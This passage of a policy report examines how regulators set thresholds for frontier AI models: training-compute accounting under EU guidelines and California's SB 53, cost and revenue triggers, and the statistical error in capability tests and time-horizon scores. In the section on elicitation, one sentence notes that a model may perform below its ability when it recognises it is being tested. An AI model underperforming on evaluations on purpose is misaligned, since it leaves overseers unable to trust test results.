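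Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method if a regulator wants only one figure, because it is simple, covers every training technique and reveals less about the model's design. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, calls the architecture method more precise and often preferable. Which method works better depends partly on the rule. Chip records show the total compute used but not what each part was for, so if a rule lets developers leave out certain activities, they need either the architecture method or separate chips for each activity.

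### What the Commission's 30% margin allows

The European Commission accepts a margin of error of 30% of the reported figure, and an estimate only has to meet it "in the providers' best judgement". The Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin is partly for estimates that providers make before training is complete, when they have to predict how efficiently the chips will run.

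If a provider reports R and its error is within the 30% margin, the true total is between 0.7R and 1.3R. The total can be above 10^25 only if R is more than about 7.7 × 10^24, and below 10^25 only if R is less than about 1.43 × 10^25. If R is between those two values, an estimate that fully meets the guidelines does not show which side of the threshold the model is on. If 15 models were spread evenly across a factor of ten around the threshold, four of them would fall in this range.

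The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, not the true one, so it allows larger overestimates than underestimates. A provider may report 10^25 for a model whose true total is anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25, which means the report can be up to 43% too high but only 23% too low.

The guidelines set no special procedure for estimates so close to the threshold that the true total could be on either side. The Commission says providers may have to notify it before training ends if they can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold, but it gives no probability. Suppose the 30% margin covers 95% of errors and models are spread evenly around the threshold. If a provider estimates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, there is then about a 35% chance that the true total is above 10^25. The provider could argue either way about whether 35% counts as "reasonably likely".

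These rules date from 18 July 2025, and there is little sign that the Commission has changed them. In April 2026, the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mentioned no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but it describes the original threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models, so it has probably misdated the 2025 document.

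### What counts as training

A model's training compute total depends on which computation the provider counts, and the Commission uses two definitions. For the lower threshold of 10^23, a provider counts only the computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, so the same model can have two correct totals.

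The broader definition includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. It excludes compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Providers have to include samples they generated and discarded, so if a model writes 100 examples and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

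The Commission lets providers leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access
- tests that only diagnose the model, such as safety evaluations
- research that helped only by teaching people something, including failed attempts at making synthetic data
- the training of a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning
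- calculations that the chips repeat in order to save memory.

The last item can be large. Chips often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating everything takes a second forward pass, which adds 2 operations to the usual 6. A developer that counted every operation its chips performed could therefore overstate its total by a third. The excess would be 25% of the reported figure, or most of the 30% margin.

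Some of the boundaries on which compute counts are awkward. If a provider keeps one synthetic example out of 100, it appears to have to count the compute used to generate all of them, but if it keeps none, it can treat the batch as a failed experiment and count nothing. In distillation, the provider counts the compute a parent model uses to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the parent, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ on the AI Act.

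California's SB 53 has a much shorter definition, which covers the original training run and later modifications to the model. It does not mention synthetic data, distillation or failed experiments, and it sets no margin of error. A developer could argue that generating synthetic data falls outside the definition because it happens before training, while an official could argue that it counts because the computation served to train the model.

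Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data could determine whether a rule applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The total is 1.15 × 10^25 with the synthetic data and 9.5 × 10^24 without it. Under the Commission's guidelines, private synthetic data counts, so the model is above the European threshold of 10^25. If the developer had published the data, the same model would be below the threshold. A run ten times larger would raise the same question at California's threshold of 10^26, where the statute is unclear on whether synthetic data counts.

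### Proposals for a common standard

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) make the broadest proposal in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count all the computation used to develop the final system, including discarded versions and the training of parent models. They argue that narrower rules give developers a reason to move work into exempt categories. They worry most about distillation, because a developer could put most of its computation into a parent model and then report only the smaller amount used to train its successor.

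Erben and colleagues wrote a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, though it gives their own views rather than the centre's. They would have developers count an activity if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Answers that a model generates during its own reinforcement learning therefore count, but a synthetic dataset that could train any model does not. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the preamble to the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

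The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions and repeated calculations, and its brief does not discuss synthetic data.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count | Leave out if reusable | Not discussed | Count |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out | Not discussed | Count, unless it is an open model |
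| Discarded versions and failed experiments | Leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Not discussed | Leave out | Count |
| Training solely to reduce risks to society | Count | Count | Not discussed | May leave out, with justification |
| Allowance for small items or approximations | None beyond the 30% margin | Activities below 20% in total need no detailed tracking | Approximations below 5% in total | Reasonable estimates |

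The proposals' totals differ even more if the developer in the example also used 3 × 10^24 FLOP on versions it abandoned, and if the parent model that generated its synthetic data took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues' rules give a total of 9.5 × 10^24, the Commission's give 1.15 × 10^25, and Casper and colleagues' give 5.45 × 10^25. The highest total is nearly six times the lowest, even with no measurement error.

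Combining models can produce an even larger difference. If a developer builds one model out of ten others that each took 10^25 FLOP, the total under the Commission's guidelines is 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, because joining existing models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide computation, and say regulators might have to reconsider it if that happens.

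Casper and colleagues would exempt data and models that a developer obtains free from public sources, because records of how others produced them are often poor and everyone can use them. But a developer could publish its own half-finished work to qualify, so they suggest still counting anything the developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such safeguard.

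Researchers also disagree about whether to count compute used for training that reduces risk. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude training such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not discourage it, but only if they show that it did not also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against judging techniques by their purpose, because safety training and capability training are often hard to tell apart.

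Leaving out small activities always lowers the reported total, whereas measurement errors can raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues nevertheless set the allowance for these omissions at 20% because that is about the size of a measurement error, the difference that remains between the two estimation methods and their average. If a developer omits 20% of its computation, the true total is 1.25 times the counted part. If it also underestimates the counted part by as much as the Commission's margin allows, the true total is about 1.6 times the reported one. The Forum's 5% limit would allow a much smaller understatement.

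Casper and colleagues also propose that developers file an itemised report listing each activity, the compute it used, how that compute was estimated and the reasons for any exemption. A regulator could then recalculate the total under a different definition without asking the developer to measure anything again.

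## How reliable are cost and revenue figures as triggers?

A developer that knows how many chip-hours a training run took can estimate its cost by multiplying that number by a price per chip-hour. This avoids the need for a utilisation figure, the least certain number in the hardware method for estimating compute. But developers obtain chips in different ways, so the same run can have several defensible cost estimates. California and New York considered cost thresholds before settling on annual revenue. Companies measure revenue far more accurately than training cost, but it is a poor guide to any particular model.

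### Three ways to price a training run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research group Epoch AI, compared three methods of estimating the cost of training a model. The simplest multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting the chips from a cloud provider.

The second method suits developers that own their chips. It counts only electricity and the value the chips lose during the run, because the chips are still useful afterward. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose roughly 28% of their value a year as newer ones improve, with the steepest losses at the start. If a chip and its share of the servers and network are worth $30,000 when training starts, an hour of use at that point costs about $1.10 before electricity. On average, estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high as those from this method.

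The third method covers the whole cost of developing a model, including experiments, failed attempts and research staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. For the four models they studied with this method, staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost.

The cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 depends heavily on which expenses are counted. The final training run cost about $40 million in depreciation and energy, while hardware costs over the whole development were about $90 million. Including staff brings the total above $100 million. Buying the chips and servers outright would have cost about $800 million.

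These are outsiders' estimates with wide error margins. For models trained on ordinary AI chips, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central depreciation estimate, slightly wider than the threefold noise used earlier. For models trained on Google's own chips, which it doesn't sell, the range is 0.2 to 5 times. One of their few checks used OPT-175B, a Meta model whose training log implied a cost of $1.98 million. The cloud method's estimate was 25% below that figure, and the depreciation method's was 65% below it.

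Much of this uncertainty is about chip-hours and hardware prices, which developers can look up in their own records. When a company reports its own costs, the choice of definition is likely to matter more than measurement error.

Epoch AI more recently estimated the cost of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at $490 million. The rental and depreciation methods both give that figure, but their agreement is weak evidence that it is right, because both start from the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours. Epoch AI worked out that number largely from xAI's vague public statements.

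Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costs in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. If costs had kept growing at the rate Cottier and colleagues measured up to 2023, 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run by then would have cost about 18 times as much as GPT-4's. Growth may have slowed, or outsiders may know too little about the newest models to estimate their cost.

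### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million. It calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. About 96% of the hours went on pre-training, and the rest went on adapting the model to longer texts and later training. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many headlines presented it as the cost of the model.

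The figure appears to be accurate for what it covers. Epoch AI calculated from the model's design that pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed. Epoch AI thought the cost was, if anything, high for such a model, and attributed this to the heavy traffic between chips that mixture-of-experts training requires. It found no evidence of under-reporting.

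The hourly price was hypothetical, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) puts the cost of a similar number of chip-hours at $2.9 million, or about $1.16 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu (2026) use $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for the same type of chip in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

Casper and colleagues object that the total leaves out the cost of R1, a reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3. But DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's pre-trained base, and Epoch AI estimates the cost of the additional training at about $1 million. If the version used to train V3 cost a similar amount, including it would raise the total by less than a fifth.

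Experiments probably cost more than the final training run. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. If DeepSeek's share was between 10% and 23%, the research compute behind V3 cost $25 million to $58 million.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimate that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in AI chips and that the capital cost of all its servers was about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two use them for trading and serving customers as well as for research. The $1.6 billion therefore covers equipment with several uses and is not the cost of developing a single model.

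| What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Reported chip-hours at $2 | $5.6 million |
| Reported chip-hours at $1.16 to $3.00 | $3.2 million to $8.4 million |
| All compute for developing the model, at 1.2 to 4 times the reported run | $6.7 million to $22 million |
| Research compute, if the final run was 10% to 23% of it | $25 million to $58 million |
| All of the company's servers | $1.6 billion |

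The highest figure is 500 times the lowest. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives the elapsed training time instead of a dollar total. It warns that pre-training hours leave out later training and repeated testing, which take a significant share of the chips' time.

### The cost tests that California and New York dropped

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have made their own reasonable assessment of the cost, based on what cloud providers charged on average when training began (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

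This wording treated owners and renters of chips alike, but it didn't specify which prices to average. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud providers often charge much less than their list prices, and used the discounted rates for three-year commitments as the closest match to what developers pay. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation, which costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour but $91 million at $1.30. Two developers training identical models could therefore make different, reasonable assumptions about price and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applied.

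Legislators added the cost condition so that the law would not spread to ordinary models as computing became cheaper, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). If a dollar buys 38% more computation each year, the rate behind Cottier and colleagues' depreciation figures, the cost of the $140 million run falls to $100 million in about a year. After that, the dollar amount would determine which models the law covered, and the compute needed to reach it would keep rising. This suits a rule meant to cover the biggest spenders, but not one meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger.

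The first draft of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (March 2025), used almost the same definition of cost. It would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, and required them to report this spending to the attorney general every year. The maximum fine would have been 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for later ones, so a developer that under-reported its costs could have reduced its fines as well as its chance of being covered.

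The legislature passed an amended version. The New York State Senate's text set fixed maximum fines and dropped the annual cost report. It based costs on average "published" prices, which are easier to check but often higher than what developers pay. It also counted only the "final training run", which leaves out more than half of the compute used to develop a model, by Cottier and colleagues' median estimate.

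In 2026, New York replaced the cost test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the earlier test was meant to cover more developers, since most of them did not yet have significant revenue.

### What revenue measures

Large companies already calculate their revenue for tax authorities, lenders and investors, and auditors often check it. A company that understated its revenue to stay below a $500 million threshold would have to mislead all of them or keep two sets of figures. Low revenue would also put off investors. Accountants can still disagree, for example about whether a developer that sells through a cloud provider should record the customer's full payment or only its own share. Accounting standards address such questions, which arise in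 every industry.

However, the state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that earns $450 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028.

Revenue also depends as much on prices and customers as on a model's quality. DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well on benchmarks as OpenAI's o1, according to Epoch AI, but sold for about a thirtieth of the price, so the same amount of use would have earned about a thirtieth of the revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

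A threshold based on total revenue can also be too broad. A car maker with $50 billion in sales would take on the heavier duties with its first model above 10^26 operations, even if it earned nothing from AI.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would make spending the main trigger. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration, and they suggest that a law could count spending on compute alone.

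Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for a spending threshold partly on measurement grounds. A compute rule has to define training and decide where one model ends and the next begins, and developers' methods change quickly. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly.

They also argue that many risks don't come from a single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine two models that are harmless separately. They compare AI to banking, where regulators supervise the institution because its products and risks change constantly. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve individual products because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory.

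Ball and Ramakrishnan first consider the objection that a developer could divide its spending among several legal entities. They reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They concede that they have no very good answer to another objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, whose spending would fall below a high threshold. They think the largest developers would still need special oversight in that case.

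Research spending is also hard to measure. If a company buys $2 billion of chips with cash, the chips lose only about $550 million of value in the first year at Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate. Only the cash figure is above the $1 billion threshold. The sample wording uses "spent", which suggests cash, but it gives no method for dividing the cost of chips used both for research and to serve customers.

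Even published accounts leave gaps. Denain and Wu think the best source on research compute is the documents companies file when selling shares to the public. But Z.ai's filing separately reports only the computing services it bought from others, not the cost of its own research hardware.

### Would two triggers work better than one?

Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules. Developers can trade one for the other, since generating training data with a model takes a lot of computation but costs less than paying people to write it, which takes none. The second trigger also provides a backup when one figure is unknown. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model will have an invoice for them but may not know how much compute they took.

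SB 1047 instead required a model to pass both thresholds. The two designs can be compared using one model at 1.5 times both thresholds and another at two-thirds of both. If both figures are unbiased and have threefold noise, a single trigger misses the larger model 27% of the time and wrongly includes the smaller one just as often.

| Relation between the two errors | Either trigger is enough: missed | Either trigger is enough: wrongly included | Both required: missed | Both required: wrongly included |
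|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 7% | 47% | 47% | 7% |
| Partly related (correlation of 0.5) | 14% | 41% | 41% | 14% |
| Identical | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

If a missed case does ten times as much harm as a wrong inclusion and the errors are unrelated, accepting either trigger cuts the expected harm from these two models by about 60%. But a regulator could do slightly better with compute alone by acting at 0.41 times the threshold, the limit calculated earlier for this level of noise. Reducing noise is therefore a weak reason to add a cost trigger.

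A better reason for a cost test is to catch compute figures that are consistently too low, but this works only if the cost comes from separate records. If a developer calculates both figures from the same log of chip-hours and leaves out a training stage, it will understate both. SB 1047's cost test had this weakness because it just put a price on the computation. Invoices for data and outside services would provide an independent check. But Casper and colleagues' definition of development leaves out human labour, so a rule based on it would have to state whether buying people's writing counts. Counting those purchases would also bring in some projects that are expensive only because they license a lot of text.

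The state laws also require companies to meet both a compute and a revenue condition before the heavier duties apply, but the revenue condition adds little error. For a company with revenue well over $500 million, almost all the risk of misclassification comes from the compute figure.

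## How large are the error bars on capability tests?

A law could apply to models that score above a threshold on a test of some dangerous ability, instead of using compute or cost. The score would be closer to what legislators worry about, but it would usually have more error than a careful compute estimate. A test has a limited number of questions, and its result depends on how hard the tester works to get good answers out of the model and on what the tester counts as success.

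### Chance and the number of questions

Suppose a model could correctly answer a share p of all the questions someone might ask on a subject. A test samples n of them, so its score depends partly on luck. The typical size of that luck is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For a model with a true rate of 50%, the standard error on 200 questions is 3.5 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 7 points either way. On 50 questions the margin is about 14 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

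The last column of the table shows how often a rule that applies to any model scoring at least 50% would miss a model whose true rate is 55%.

| Questions | 95% margin at a true rate of 50% | Chance of missing a model at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 24% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 8% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that questions are unrelated, but in many tests they are not. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to get several questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without adjusting for related questions. On DROP, the correct, adjusted standard error was 1.34 points, three times the unadjusted 0.44. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics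 problems, each in ten languages, the adjusted standard error was nearly twice the unadjusted one.

A model may also answer the same question differently on different tries. Asking each question several times averages out this variation, but not the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Four answers per question would then reduce the 7-point margin on 200 questions to about 5, and no number of repeats could reduce it below 4.

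A law could name the exact questions, which would remove the error from sampling them, because the score on those questions would then be the legal test. If the model answered each of the 200 questions four times, the margin of error in the same example would fall below 3 points. But developers could train their models on a published list, so a high score would be weak evidence of the underlying ability.

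Comparing two models takes even more questions. This matters in Europe, where providers can use benchmark results to argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP falls short of the most advanced ones. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 970 unrelated questions to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time. With 198 questions, it could detect a gap that reliably only if the gap were at least 13 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. The paper *evalci* (2026), which covers software for these calculations, points out that when one model is tested twice, its scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

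### Tools, attempts and money

Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. The result depends on the wording of the instructions, the software the model can use, the number of attempts it gets and how much the tester spends on computation. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. If the user can recognise a correct solution, the 89% figure better reflects what they can achieve with the model.

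A test score is therefore closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than to a measurement of it, unless the model saw the answers in training. Someone with better tools or more patience may get better results from the same model.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on the same multiple-choice questions in several equivalent wordings. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on about 15% to 30% of the questions. That share is the most a score could move across those wordings, and it is at least twice the 7-point margin of error from sampling 200 questions. Scores can move less than that because some changes turn wrong answers into right ones and others do the opposite.

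*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) uses a method that could help regulators distinguish a model's ability from its luck with how questions are worded. It tests about 20 models on a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question, then compares each model's ordinary accuracy with the share of questions the model answers correctly in at least one wording.

Better tools and larger budgets can raise a model's scores after release, so a score from release day can go out of date without another large training run. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computation to produce each answer. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, either because it recognises that it is being tested or for some other reason.

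Weak elicitation biases scores downward, and adding questions does not reduce that bias. A developer that would avoid legal duties if its model scored low also has little reason to improve the elicitation.

### One success or four in a row

After collecting the answers, the tester still has to decide what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

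The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough to pass a family, all five scored 100%. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

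Much of the drop for the best models comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built the families around questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in a trial, so the results probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

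The score a rule should use depends on the danger. Someone looking for a single flaw in a computer network can try again and again, so the lenient score is more relevant. The strict score is more relevant for an operation that fails if any of its many steps goes wrong. A threshold of 90% would cover all of the five best models under lenient scoring but only some of them under strict scoring.

### Time horizons and combined indexes

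One of the most widely cited capability scores, the 50% time horizon, summarises a model's results on many tasks, mostly in software, in one number. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026), the nonprofit that developed the measure, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and recalculating the horizon.

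The estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was no more precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for them were often guesses. The model was also close to the top of what the test could measure, so the results could hardly rule out a much longer horizon.

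METR has since added longer tasks. The full title of its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The upper bound of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the lower bound, a gap equal to roughly 13 months of progress at that rate.

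These intervals leave out some of the error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about the human times widens the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

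A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR fits a smooth curve to the model's successes and failures, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *How to game the METR plot* objects that large conclusions about AI progress have rested on just 14 task samples. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours and those failures pulled the curve down.

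Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legal threshold set at "twice the current horizon" would represent a different amount of progress depending on the current horizon.

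Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that it doesn't rely on one set of tasks, but the score then depends on the mix of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Astra scores 170 on mathematics, so the gap between its mathematics and software scores is three times its overall lead over Fable. Overall scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Astra at 169, so within a few months the model would have moved from below to above a threshold of 168.

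### Could a legal line rest on these scores?

The two time-horizon intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.27 or 0.28 on the logarithmic scale used earlier for compute. That is almost the same as the threefold noise in the earlier compute examples, and nearly five times the noise of a compute estimate that meets the European Commission's 30% margin. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, a model with a true horizon of 60 hours would score below it about a quarter of the time.

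A guard band would help. The action limit calculated earlier for threefold noise, 0.41 times the threshold, would be about 16 hours for a 40-hour threshold. If horizons double every 3.6 months, this guard band would bring the leading developers under the rule only four or five months sooner.

If a fine required 95% confidence, the measured horizon would have to reach about 115 hours. The published intervals could therefore support a rule that triggers closer supervision, but hardly one that punishes a developer for crossing a threshold. Either rule could still go wrong if the measurements share a bias, such as weak elicitation or a systematic error in the human times.

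### What companies do when the tests are inconclusive

AI companies already have to make decisions with tests this imprecise. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such commitments are voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a company's own decision rule can become legally binding.

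One approach is to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a safety buffer to cover the ability a model might gain between rounds of tests. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold below the level it considers critical. The company prepares its response when a model reaches the alert threshold, because the model might pass the critical level before the next tests. Both are guard bands, although they allow for growth in ability as well as measurement error.

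OpenAI's 2025 framework treats certain scores on automated tests as indications that a model may have a capability. When a model reaches one of those scores, experts can investigate further, and an internal safety group advises the company's leaders on whether to treat the model as having the capability.

Companies have also acted without proof that a model was dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability level that calls for them. Two months later OpenAI, as a precaution, treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their models could give meaningful help with biological weapons.

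Ruling out a capability takes a lot of testing. If a model fails all 50 tasks on a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. To exclude a rate above 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row, and the result would hold only for the tools and instructions used in that test. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out a capability will therefore restrict some harmless models. Unless the framework specifies how much doubt is acceptable, two companies with identical results can make different decisions.

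Anthropic's July 2026 policy puts a number on one of its thresholds, and this example shows how hard a numerical threshold is to apply. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if AI capabilities are advancing at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's own contribution, rather than, say, extra computing power, is plausibly the cause.

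METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate was that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The threshold is almost exactly in the middle of that interval, so on those figures alone the chance that Anthropic had crossed it was about even.

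Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had no part in the METR study, concluded that it already had. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic, citing the risk of helping competitors, removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

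### The case for capability triggers, and two objections

A capability trigger narrows the proxy gap because it measures the dangerous ability more directly. It would also need less revision as training becomes more efficient, because a given level of ability stays the same however little compute it takes to reach.

Critics object that triggers based on capability tests come late, since a model has to exist before anyone can test it. By the time a final score is ready, the company may be using the model internally, and someone could steal it. Testing partly trained models would give some warning, though the last stages of training and better tools can add abilities afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder.

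The tests are also hard to standardise. A law that named METR's tasks in early 2026 would have relied on a test that was almost too easy to measure Claude Opus 4.6 by March. Replacing the tasks keeps the measure useful, but a score of 20 hours on the new set may not mean the same as 20 hours on the old one, and a developer could reasonably ask which set applies to its model.

Even with an agreed test, it would still be unclear what a score means for a model's use in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. A threshold based on the index could therefore cover both of those models, while one based on the employee standard would cover neither.

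## Does accuracy matter if compute is a weak guide to capability?

Measuring training compute to within 30% may be wasted effort if models with the same compute differ greatly in what they can do. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised an early version of this objection in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only large and expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, according to Legal Dive.

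Two models discussed earlier show how weak a guide compute can be. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek's V3, released five months later, took about 3 × 10^24 for pre-training, roughly a thirteenth as much. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3's pre-trained base did better than Llama's on mathematics and code, and about as well or better on language. The European threshold of 10^25 lies between the two, so the law presumes that only Llama, the weaker model in those tests, poses a systemic risk. This is a single, extreme pair, but no plausible error in measuring either model would matter as much as this mismatch.

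### How much a weak proxy excuses

The earlier model of measurement error can include the proxy gap. Suppose the rule is meant to cover models above some level of capability, and express each model's capability as the compute a typical developer would need to match it. An efficient developer's model then counts as larger than its real training total, and a wasteful developer's as smaller. If this scatter is independent of measurement error, the two combine as

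s(total) = √(s(measurement)² + s(proxy)²)

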